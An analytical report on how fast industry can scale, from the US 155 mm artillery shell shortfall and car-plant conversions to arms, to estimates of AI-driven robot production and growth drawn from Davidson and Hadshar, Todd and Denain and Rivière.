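In 2022 the United States made about 14,000 artillery shells a month in 155 mm, the standard calibre of Western howitzers. The government set a target of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that output was 36,000 a month in March 2026, citing the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). An Army official confirmed that the figure was unchanged in July, according to the Polish outlet Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja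 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

Output grew about 2.6-fold in roughly three and a half years, which would be respectable for a peacetime industry but was far too little to replace what the country used. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, reports that aid to Ukraine, training and foreign sales had drawn American stocks down by more than 3.6 million rounds since the war began. Had the factories made 36,000 a month for that entire period, they would have produced about 1.8 million, so most of the shells used in those years must have come from stock.

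Some plants forge the steel bodies of shells, and others fill them with explosive and pack them. The audit covers four plants that make the bodies.

| Shell bodies per month | Route | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | Existing plant, upgraded | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | Existing plant, expanded | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | Existing plant, expanded | 15,000 | 10,000 |
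| Mesquite, Texas | New plant | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The new plant accounts for 30,000 of the 55,000 shell bodies in the shortfall, and the existing plants for 25,000. Expanding existing plants clearly worked better here, but it wasn't reliable either. Breaking Defense attributes Scranton's shortfall to problems upgrading its equipment.

The auditors call shell bodies the limiting factor for reaching 100,000 a month. But shell bodies were probably not the limit in March 2026, when the plants made 10,000 more of them than the country made complete rounds. Some of the extra bodies may have gone into stock, but the Army had also missed its loading goal.

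The Army expects to fix loading first. *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble* (Chambers, 2026) describes a plant that opened in Parsons, Kansas, in April 2026 and should eventually load 12,000 rounds a month. It cost the Army $36 million. With this plant, another in Arkansas and a modernised one in Iowa, the Army plans to be able to load 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027. But if every existing body plant met its goal and Mesquite made the 20,000 a month now proposed, there would be only 91,000 bodies a month to load, leaving about a third of the loading capacity unused.

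Parsons was the Army's thirteenth ribbon-cutting in its munitions expansion. Output of complete rounds was the same three months later.

### A finished building with the wrong machines

The Army ordered the Mesquite plant in November 2022 from General Dynamics, which already ran the shell works at Scranton. It opened in May 2024, about 18 months later, which is as long as Chrysler's Detroit tank plant took to reach full production. By March 2026, 40 months after the order, Mesquite had cost $469 million and had not made any acceptable shell bodies.

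The plan was a sort of conversion inside a new building. General Dynamics bought production lines designed for the M107, a shell from the 1950s, and tried to adapt them to the newer M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials thought this would be quicker than waiting for new lines because the M107 lines were available immediately. They knew nobody had shown that the equipment could meet American specifications, and called the project "high-risk, high-reward". The company missed early milestones within seven months.

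In August 2025 the Army told General Dynamics to stop work while they dealt with the problems. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that the company will spend $200 million of its own money and replace the machines, which came from the Turkish firm Repkon. The Army intends to get another 9,000 shell bodies a month from other suppliers, but not until December 2028.

Adapting available machines was a reasonable idea, and it often worked in 1942. But so many firms were doing it then that one could fail without much harm, whereas the Army was relying on Mesquite for 30 percent of its target.

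Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, did better at Unterlüß in Lower Saxony, where it broke ground on a new shell plant in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. The company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025 and to reach 350,000 a year, or about 29,000 a month, in 2027. If it meets that target, the plant will have taken about three years from ground-breaking to reach its planned rate.

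Unterlüß and Mesquite took about the same time to build and have similar planned output. The obvious difference is that Rheinmetall was repeating a process it already ran, on a site where it had made and tested ammunition for generations. Unterlüß is hardly a greenfield plant by this report's definition. Like the extensions to American aircraft factories in 1940, it had foremen, experienced engineers and a test range next door. Still, its 2027 rate is a company target, and Mesquite's targets looked just as good when that plant opened.

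The next round of American spending also favours old sites. In November 2026 the Army signed a contract worth up to $4.17 billion for new facilities at its government-owned, contractor-operated ammunition plants, with work running until late 2031. Many of these plants have operated since the Second World War, as RBC-Ukraine's *США розширить заводи з виробництва боєприпасів* notes. Planning may not have kept up with the funding, a problem similar to one the War Department had in 1917. Peck's (2026) *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* reports that the Government Accountability Office found no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need.

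### Explosives, rocket motors and approval

To be fired, a shell also needs a fuze, a primer and propellant, each often made in a different factory. The Defense Contract Management Agency announced in April 2026 that an upgraded plant would more than double its output of artillery propellant charges, to 80,000 containers a month. Explosives production may take longer to expand. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports since. In late 2024 the Army hired Repkon's American arm to build a TNT plant in Kentucky, due in 2028. None of these components seems to have held shell output at 36,000 a month, but any of them could limit it as the supply of shell bodies grows.

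Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* identifies solid rocket motors as the biggest constraint on missile production. Workers have to mix the propellant, cast it into a casing and let it cure, in buildings spaced far apart in case one explodes. A car factory has plenty of floor space but isn't suitable for this work.

The Pentagon wants annual production capacity for the PAC-3, the interceptor that Patriot batteries fire, to rise from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030. Converting existing plants helps only to the extent that it increases the supply of the scarcest part. For example, if carmakers could supply housings for 2,000 interceptors next year but motor makers could supply only 700 motors, the country would get 700 interceptors and 1,300 spare housings.

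The government is trying to expand the supply of these parts by guaranteeing demand, as it did for machine tools in 1941. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD* describes seven-year agreements, some covering motor cases, that set minimum annual purchases. The guarantee is limited because Congress must still approve the money each year.

New suppliers also have to prove that their products work. Lockheed Martin now makes almost 14,000 GMLRS artillery rockets a year, ahead of schedule, at an existing plant in Arkansas. In November 2026 it announced the first test of a motor from a new supplier, which it doesn't expect to qualify until 2027, as OKDIARIO's *Lockheed Martin ya fabrica casi 14.000 cohetes GMLRS al año* reports.

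Approval delayed three of these cases in different ways. For ventilators, officials could speed up approval by accepting a simpler standard and more legal risk. Vaccine was ready at Marburg before the regulator approved the plant, so paperwork and testing delayed it by some weeks. At Mesquite, the parts failed to meet the specification, so the inspectors were not at fault. An army can't easily waive that specification, because a faulty shell can kill the crew that fires it.

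### Car and rail plants turning to arms

European and American carmakers have been looking for defence work because many of their plants are underused. Huang (2026), in *From assembly lines to front lines, defense opens new opportunities for automakers*, also cites tariffs and Chinese competition as reasons. Unlike the carmakers of 1941, today's owners often want a new use for a plant, whether arms or, possibly, robots. But they have announced much more than they have produced.

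| | Agreement | Converted floor space | Goods produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNDS, Görlitz | Takeover agreed in February 2025 | More than half the site | Tank hulls, turret housings, vehicle modules and 40 cabins |
| Volkswagen, Osnabrück | Sale announced in September 2026 | None reported | None, still building cars |
| Mercedes-Benz and Tytan | Deal to adapt vans for drone defence, June 2026 | None reported | None reported |
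| Mercedes-Benz and KNDS | Reported talks | None | None |
| General Motors and Ford | Talks on missile parts, June 2026 | None | None |

**Görlitz** is the only one with substantial arms production. KNDS, a French-German tank maker, is taking over a plant in eastern Germany where Alstom built railway carriages. OKDIARIO, retelling a company press release, reports that just over a year after the agreement, KNDS had converted more than 376,000 square feet. The plant was making hulls and turret housings for the Leopard 2 tank and modules for the Boxer armoured vehicle, and had built its 40th cabin for a protected transport vehicle.

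Railway carriages and tank hulls are both large welded steel structures, so many of the welders' skills carry over. KNDS also planned to keep 350 to 400 of about 700 employees. The plant was going to stop making its old product anyway, so the conversion gave up little output. But the plant makes parts rather than complete vehicles, and sends the cabins to Munich for painting. Without a published monthly rate, the 40 cabins show only that production has started.

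OKDIARIO claims that a site like this can switch to defence much faster than a company can build a new factory, which is plausible for welded structures. But the comparison with Unterlüß suggests a smaller advantage than one might expect, with first output in about a year or less after conversion, compared with 18 months at Unterlüß.

Volkswagen plans to sell its Osnabrück plant to the investment firm Aurelius Capital and the state of Lower Saxony. The first project would be air-defence equipment for the Israeli company Rafael. Hürriyet Daily News' *Volkswagen plant to be converted for Israeli defence group* reports that Volkswagen described this only as "potential" manufacture and that the plant was still making Volkswagen and Porsche models, so the conversion had not started.

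The American talks are at an even earlier stage. In late June 2026 the White House said that General Motors and Ford were discussing how their spare capacity could help make Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot systems. Williams (2026), in *Your Local Ford Or GM Factory Could Soon Be Making Missile Parts*, found no final agreement with either company. The companies might make common components or advise on production methods, which would be useful but would not increase the supply of rocket motors.

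### Time to rate, compared

Times in the table run from the first call, order or public decision, except for Unterlüß, where they run from ground-breaking and so leave out the planning. The fast cases are mostly light products that firms could assemble from bought parts or make on simple machines. The slow cases involve heavy forging and also began with little spare capacity, so it is hard to tell how much each factor slowed them. However, the documented delays in shell production came from equipment, and there is little sign that plants lacked workers.

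| Case | Route | Product | Starting slack | Time to first output | Time to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Reopened, converted and new lines | Masks | Over half of capacity idle | Days for reopened lines, weeks for converted ones | 4 weeks to reach 116 million a day |
| General Motors, Kokomo | Conversion | Ventilators | Car plants closed by lockdown | 1 month | 2 to 3 months, judged by the delivery schedule |
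| Penlon and partners, Britain | Conversion | Ventilators | Car plants closed, medical suppliers busy | 4 weeks | About 2 months |
| BioNTech, Marburg | Purchase and refit | Vaccine | Working plant with its staff | 5 months, or 7 to the first shipped doses | Unclear |
| Existing American and Canadian plants | Expansion | 155 mm shells | Little | Already producing | Not reached: 36% of the target after about 3½ years |
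| General Dynamics, Mesquite | New plant, adapted machines | 155 mm shell bodies | Little | None after 40 months | Not reached |
| Rheinmetall, Unterlüß | New plant on an old arms site | 155 mm shells | Little | About 18 months | About 3 years, if it meets its 2027 target |
| KNDS, Görlitz | Conversion | Tank and vehicle parts | Rail plant its owner was giving up | About a year or less | Unclear |
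| Volkswagen, Osnabrück | Proposed conversion | Possibly air-defence parts | Still building cars | None yet | None yet |

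## How much slack an AI-driven expansion would have

Some researchers expect AI to be able to run robots that can do almost any physical job. Robots and factories would then build more robots and factories at a growing pace. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast this growth could be in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, written for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Other writers cite the car plants of the Second World War as evidence that industry can grow very quickly, but the wartime ramp began with millions of people out of work, and an AI-driven one might not.

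### Tenfold output before the robots arrive

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers. People would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time, reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain spread over some years. The figure is the product of three guesses:

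- Workers would produce about twice as much, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms would produce about three times as much, since top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average one.
- The number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs.

These multiply to 12, which they round down to 10. Top firms presumably have some of the best workers already, so the multiplication may count part of the gain twice. But the estimate uses American data, and Davidson accepts that it could be too low for poorer countries.

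A sixfold rise in productivity (the first two factors) would far exceed any in the wartime record. American aircraft makers raised their productivity only about 3.5-fold, even when measured by the weight of planes produced.

Existing plants are a further limit, because doubling the workforce can double output only if the plants have idle hours. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter pointed out that metal plants, chemical plants and most mines already run around the clock. The commenter thought that AI direction could not produce ten times as much of today's goods, but that factories might produce ten times the value by switching to something much more valuable, such as robots. Part of the tenfold gain would then come from conversion.

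### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

Davidson and Hadshar measure how fast expansion would be once robots can do all physical work by how long the number of robots would take to double. The most recent doubling took six years. They estimate that a doubling might take about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

They get there in two ways. One is to ask how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. They give American manufacturing's output in 2022 as $2.6 billion, after subtracting purchased inputs, and its physical capital as $5.4 billion. They must mean trillions, since a single large company can be bigger than that, but the ratio is the same either way:

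**5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years**

They then shorten this to a year or less, because AI control might make the same capital two to four times as productive. They leave out labour costs, very roughly half the total, on the grounds that automated factories could make up for them by running day and night.

This calculation assumes that all factory output goes into new capital. In the discussion, Davidson noted that the economy now reinvests only about 20 percent of output, and that at this rate doublings would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling time would become five years. By comparison, the United States devoted 40 percent of its output to the war in 1943, with rationing and a ban on making cars.

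The tenfold gain would make such a high rate of reinvestment easier to accept. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and consumption stayed at 80, the economy could reinvest 92 percent of its output without anyone becoming poorer. The one-year figure therefore depends heavily on the earlier stage going well.

The ratio also covers only manufacturing. New factories need ore, electricity and transport, and mines and power stations generally take more capital per dollar of output than factories. In reply to a similar objection, Davidson said the calculation implicitly includes resources, because some of the capital could go into mining. But the ratio would have to include mines and power stations for that reply to work.

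#### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The other method compares the value of a robot's work with the robot's cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

Current robots could not work those hours. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that limited battery life causes over 50 percent downtime. A robot that works half of every week works 84 hours, about twice the hours of a normal job instead of three times, and takes seven months to pay for itself. Better batteries or a power cable might solve this.

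New factories make a bigger difference. The $100,000 cost includes only a small charge for the factory because the owner spreads the building's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double every year, the number of factories has to double too, so the owner must recover the cost of each new factory in one year instead of ten.

Suppose the factory accounts for $20,000 of the robot's cost. If the doubling time is *T* years, that charge rises by a factor of 10/*T*, and the robot breaks even when

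**240,000 × *T* = 80,000 + 20,000 × (10 ÷ *T*)**

This gives a doubling time of about 1.1 years. If the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, it would be 2.0 years. These assumed shares match the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by a looser argument. They note that factories normally take one to two years to build, and that doubling in five months would mean building them in weeks. They then lower their estimate to a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

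They put less weight on this method, and their appendix ends with a more cautious figure of "a few years".

#### Faster doublings later

They expect the doublings to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. In most industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times, and they settle on one to five doublings for robots. If the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the first doubling takes five years, the same growth would take 26 years.

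Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, may fall in cost more slowly and hold back everything else. Mines could plausibly do this. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cited average times of more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson replied that a mine that takes three years to build doesn't limit the economy to doubling every three years, because builders could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That is true, but they would have to commit to those mines when the economy was an eighth of the size it would be when the mines opened.

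Energy could also limit the expansion. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so an expansion powered only by today's panels would struggle to double much faster than once a year. Existing power stations could supply the first few rounds of growth, but like idle factories, they are a reserve that an expansion can use only once.

### A billion robots from car factories

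Todd argues more directly for conversion in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He reasons that carmakers switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, and that they would have an enormous financial incentive to switch to making robots that could replace human workers.

He measures car-making capacity by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if half of that capacity carries over, the same factories could make about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this to a billion and thinks they could reach it in perhaps under five years. He thinks it would take much longer without car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles every year.

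An estimate based on floor space is much lower. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year and that a humanoid robot factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot. At the first rate, world car output implies about 900 million square feet of factory space. That space could produce roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

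The robot figure is one factory's target, cut by 40 percent, and that factory now makes at most 500 robots a year. Mature factories might fit far more production into the same space, since robots are much smaller than cars. Still, scaling from car production by weight seems the worse guide, because a robot has many more motors and joints than a car, and machining and aligning those takes longer than pressing a body panel.

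A commenter on Todd's article rejected the comparison of robots with cars, and compared them instead with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which workers still largely build by hand. The commenter added that car factories' several layers of suppliers would also have to change their products and that each robot would need calibrating, and expected this to take 20 years. That looks too pessimistic for simple designs, since manufacturers are already making humanoids in the thousands, but the point about suppliers is a good one.

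#### The wartime growth rate

In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the online discussion of Todd's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked the estimate against wartime aircraft production. He thought aircraft output had risen about tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled annually. From this he guessed that humans could raise robot output from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. With superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) directing the work, he expected output to reach that rate within about one year.

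Growth from 10,000 to a billion in five years means a tenfold rise every year. American aircraft output rose 16-fold in total over the five years to 1944. Even tank output, which started from almost nothing, rose only about 4.6-fold a year over three years. Todd replied that the wartime economy had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years, which understates the gap. Kokotajlo's faster forecast depends almost entirely on what superintelligence could do, which can't be tested against the wartime record.

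#### The part most likely to run short

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They don't expect that pace to last, because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

They find that most components are plentiful, except for precision reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six of one kind and four of another, plus some smaller ones. The world makes about three million of the first kind and two million of the second each year, enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

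The reducer bottleneck is much like the machine-tool shortage of 1941. A converted car factory can't produce robots without reducers, however much floor space it has. But reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold in a few years if demand were high enough.

They consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. To meet Todd's estimate of a billion after five years, output would have to rise at least 100-fold in the remaining two years. They assume human engineers and managers run the expansion and don't account for robots helping to build robots, so superintelligence could make their figures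 far too low.

Their historical comparisons may also overstate how much an AI-driven surge in demand would speed up growth. They find that sudden demand raised annual growth multiples by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, but several of these come from the Second World War, and the American ones began with a lot of slack. American shell production since 2022, a closer match for today's labour market, grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

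### Spare plant and spare workers in 2026

American unemployment was a little over 4 percent at the end of 2025, compared with 14.6 percent in 1940 on the standard series. Factories have more room than the labour market does. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives these figures for output as a percentage of capacity:

| | Average, 1972–2025 | High, 1988–89 | Low, 2009 | September 2026 |
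|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 78.2 | 85.5 | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| Mining | 85.2 | 86.3 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| Crude processing | 84.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Finished goods | 76.6 | 83.3 | 66.3 | 73.7 |

Manufacturing was using slightly less of its capacity than average. Asianet Newsable's *US Industrial Production Declines 0.4 Percent Amid Utilities Downturn* (2026) reports that the rate was 76 percent in October. A return to the 1988–89 rate would raise output by about 13 percent, a small reserve compared with steel in 1938, when mills could have more than doubled their output.

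In addition, most of the spare capacity is in factories that make finished goods. Mines were using more of their capacity than in 1988–89, so if car plants switched to making robots and ran at full capacity, they could soon be short of metal.

The Federal Reserve also estimates that manufacturing capacity grew by 1.0 percent in the year to September. At that rate, it would take about 70 years to double. Firms could build much faster if they had a reason to, as chipmakers already do, but the one-year doubling time would require growth far above the current rate.

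These percentages leave out most of the nights and weekends when plants sit idle. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that light manufacturing runs about 100 hours a week. The figure came from an AI model and is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, running all 168 hours would raise output by two-thirds. That would also require two-thirds more material from metal and chemical plants, which already run around the clock.

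Carmakers have more spare capacity than most manufacturers, which explains the search for defence work that Huang describes. A plant making tank parts can't also make robots, so a government that had already converted car plants to arms production would have fewer left to convert to robots.

### Conversions in Memphis and Fremont

AI companies have already converted some factories. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned an empty Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. The company says this took 122 days. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power.

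The Memphis project was faster than any of the wartime conversions, but the old factory supplied little more than a building and a site. The chips came from plants in Taiwan that had been running for years. A data centre also needs no dies, fixtures or trained assembly workers, so most of the work is installing equipment. The project is good evidence that an empty building can save time, but weak evidence of how fast a car plant could switch to making robots.

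Tesla's plan for its car plant at Fremont, California, is a better test of that. In January 2026 the company said it would stop making the Model S and Model X there and use the space to build its humanoid robot, Optimus, eventually aiming for a million a year. Both cars were selling poorly, so Tesla was giving up little. General Motors and Toyota ran the plant until 2010, so the site had already changed owners and products once.

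The goal of a million humanoids a year is a company target. Denain and Rivière's figures for a basic design imply that it is twice as many as the world's reducer makers could currently supply with parts. Fremont could therefore finish its conversion on time and still wait years for enough parts to reach the target. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's Louisville plant, which took 8 to 10 months to convert from petrol to electric vehicles, as a guide to how long a full refit takes, but switching between kinds of car is a smaller change than switching from cars to humanoids.

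### Could AI create its own slack?

The first robot factories would need few people, which makes low unemployment less of an obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. The floor space is roughly an eighth of the world's car-factory space on the figures above, and the workforce is less than half that of the American car industry in 1941. Suppliers would need many more people, but a country at full employment could still find them.

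AI might also put office workers out of work, and some of them would take factory jobs. People who are not looking for work now might join them, as such people did in the Second World War. But these workers might not be available when factories need them. If AI replaced office staff several years before robots were ready, many of the staff would have found other jobs or retired by then. Others might prefer to live on benefits, as a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested. Those who did take factory jobs would need training, and a former accountant can learn to assemble a gearbox much sooner than to run a precision grinder.

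Robots themselves would eventually be the largest source of labour. If they were as capable as the average worker, ten million robots working 84 hours a week would do the work of about 21 million people in 40-hour jobs. American employment, including the armed forces, rose by 19.4 million between 1940 and 1945, so one year's production of ten million robots would match the whole wartime increase.

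Working that many hours requires very reliable machines. The robotics executive Melonie Wise says in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, and that many customers therefore expect equipment to work 99.99 percent of the time. For a line scheduled to run around the clock, this allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. She says the humanoid maker Agility has reached this standard in some specific jobs, but not with a general-purpose robot.

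Robots also need repairs. A commenter on Todd's estimate calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and wear out two engines and three transmissions. Todd accepted that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. Some of the new robots would therefore spend their time maintaining the others, unless human technicians did that work.

#### Taking capacity from other goods

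Diverting resources from other uses requires no slack. If robots are valuable enough, robot makers can outbid other users for steel, motors and factory space, and households will buy fewer cars. Todd expects early profit margins of 90 to 99 percent on robots, which would let their makers outbid almost anyone.

Firms with plenty of civilian orders resisted conversion in 1941 and again during the Korean War because they expected war orders to disappear. Robots, however, could be a bigger business than cars, so today's carmakers would probably need less pressure to convert, at least in plants that are losing money.

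Diversion could increase robot production enormously, because so few factories make robots now. Its effect on total machinery output would be much smaller. By the Federal Reserve's weights, vehicles and parts make up 5.8 percent of American industrial production and business equipment 9.3 percent. If every vehicle and parts plant switched to making equipment, output of business equipment would rise by at most about 60 percent, and the true figure would be lower because business equipment already includes some vehicles. A country can also divert those plants only once, and after that it has to build more to expand further.

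### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three countries each start with the capacity to make one unit of robots a year. Ash and Birch have car plants and spend a year converting them, which raises their capacity tenfold. Cedar has nothing to convert and starts building new plants immediately. Once new plants are the only source of growth, capacity doubles every two years in Ash and every year in Birch and Cedar.

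| Robot capacity | Ash: conversion, slow building | Birch: conversion, fast building | Cedar: no conversion, fast building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Year 5 | 40 | 160 | 32 |
| Year 7 | 80 | 640 | 128 |

Ash is far ahead of Cedar after a year, but Cedar overtakes it between years 5 and 6. If Ash had twice as many car plants to convert, it would gain one doubling, equal to two years of its later growth. Birch stays five times ahead of Cedar because conversion gives it a head start without changing how fast it grows afterwards.

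American war production peaked about two years after Pearl Harbor, and the war ended before the country had to keep doubling its plant. The wartime record is therefore useful for estimating the jump in output from converting existing plants, but not for estimating how long an economy could keep doubling.

How fast capacity doubles after conversion depends on more than construction time. Suppose each dollar of capital produces *a* dollars of output a year, the economy reinvests a share *r* of it, and a new plant takes *L* years to build. The plants that open today were started *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. If nothing wears out, the growth rate *g* satisfies

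**g = r × a × e^(−gL)**

and the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *g*. The last term is why slow mines delay growth without stopping it. The table uses the two-year payback that Davidson and Hadshar calculate for American manufacturing and the one-year payback they expect with AI. The building times are roughly those that Denain and Rivière give for a fast project in China and a typical one in the West.

| Time for capital to produce its own value | Share reinvested | Doubling time if plants take 9 months | Doubling time if plants take 2 years |
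|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 100% | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 20% | 4.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 years | 20% | 7.4 years | 8.2 years |

Building plants in nine months instead of two years shortens the doubling time by only six to ten months, while reinvesting everything instead of 20 percent shortens it by three to six years. On these assumptions, the speed of a long expansion would depend more on how much output people are willing to reinvest in new factories than on how quickly they can build them.
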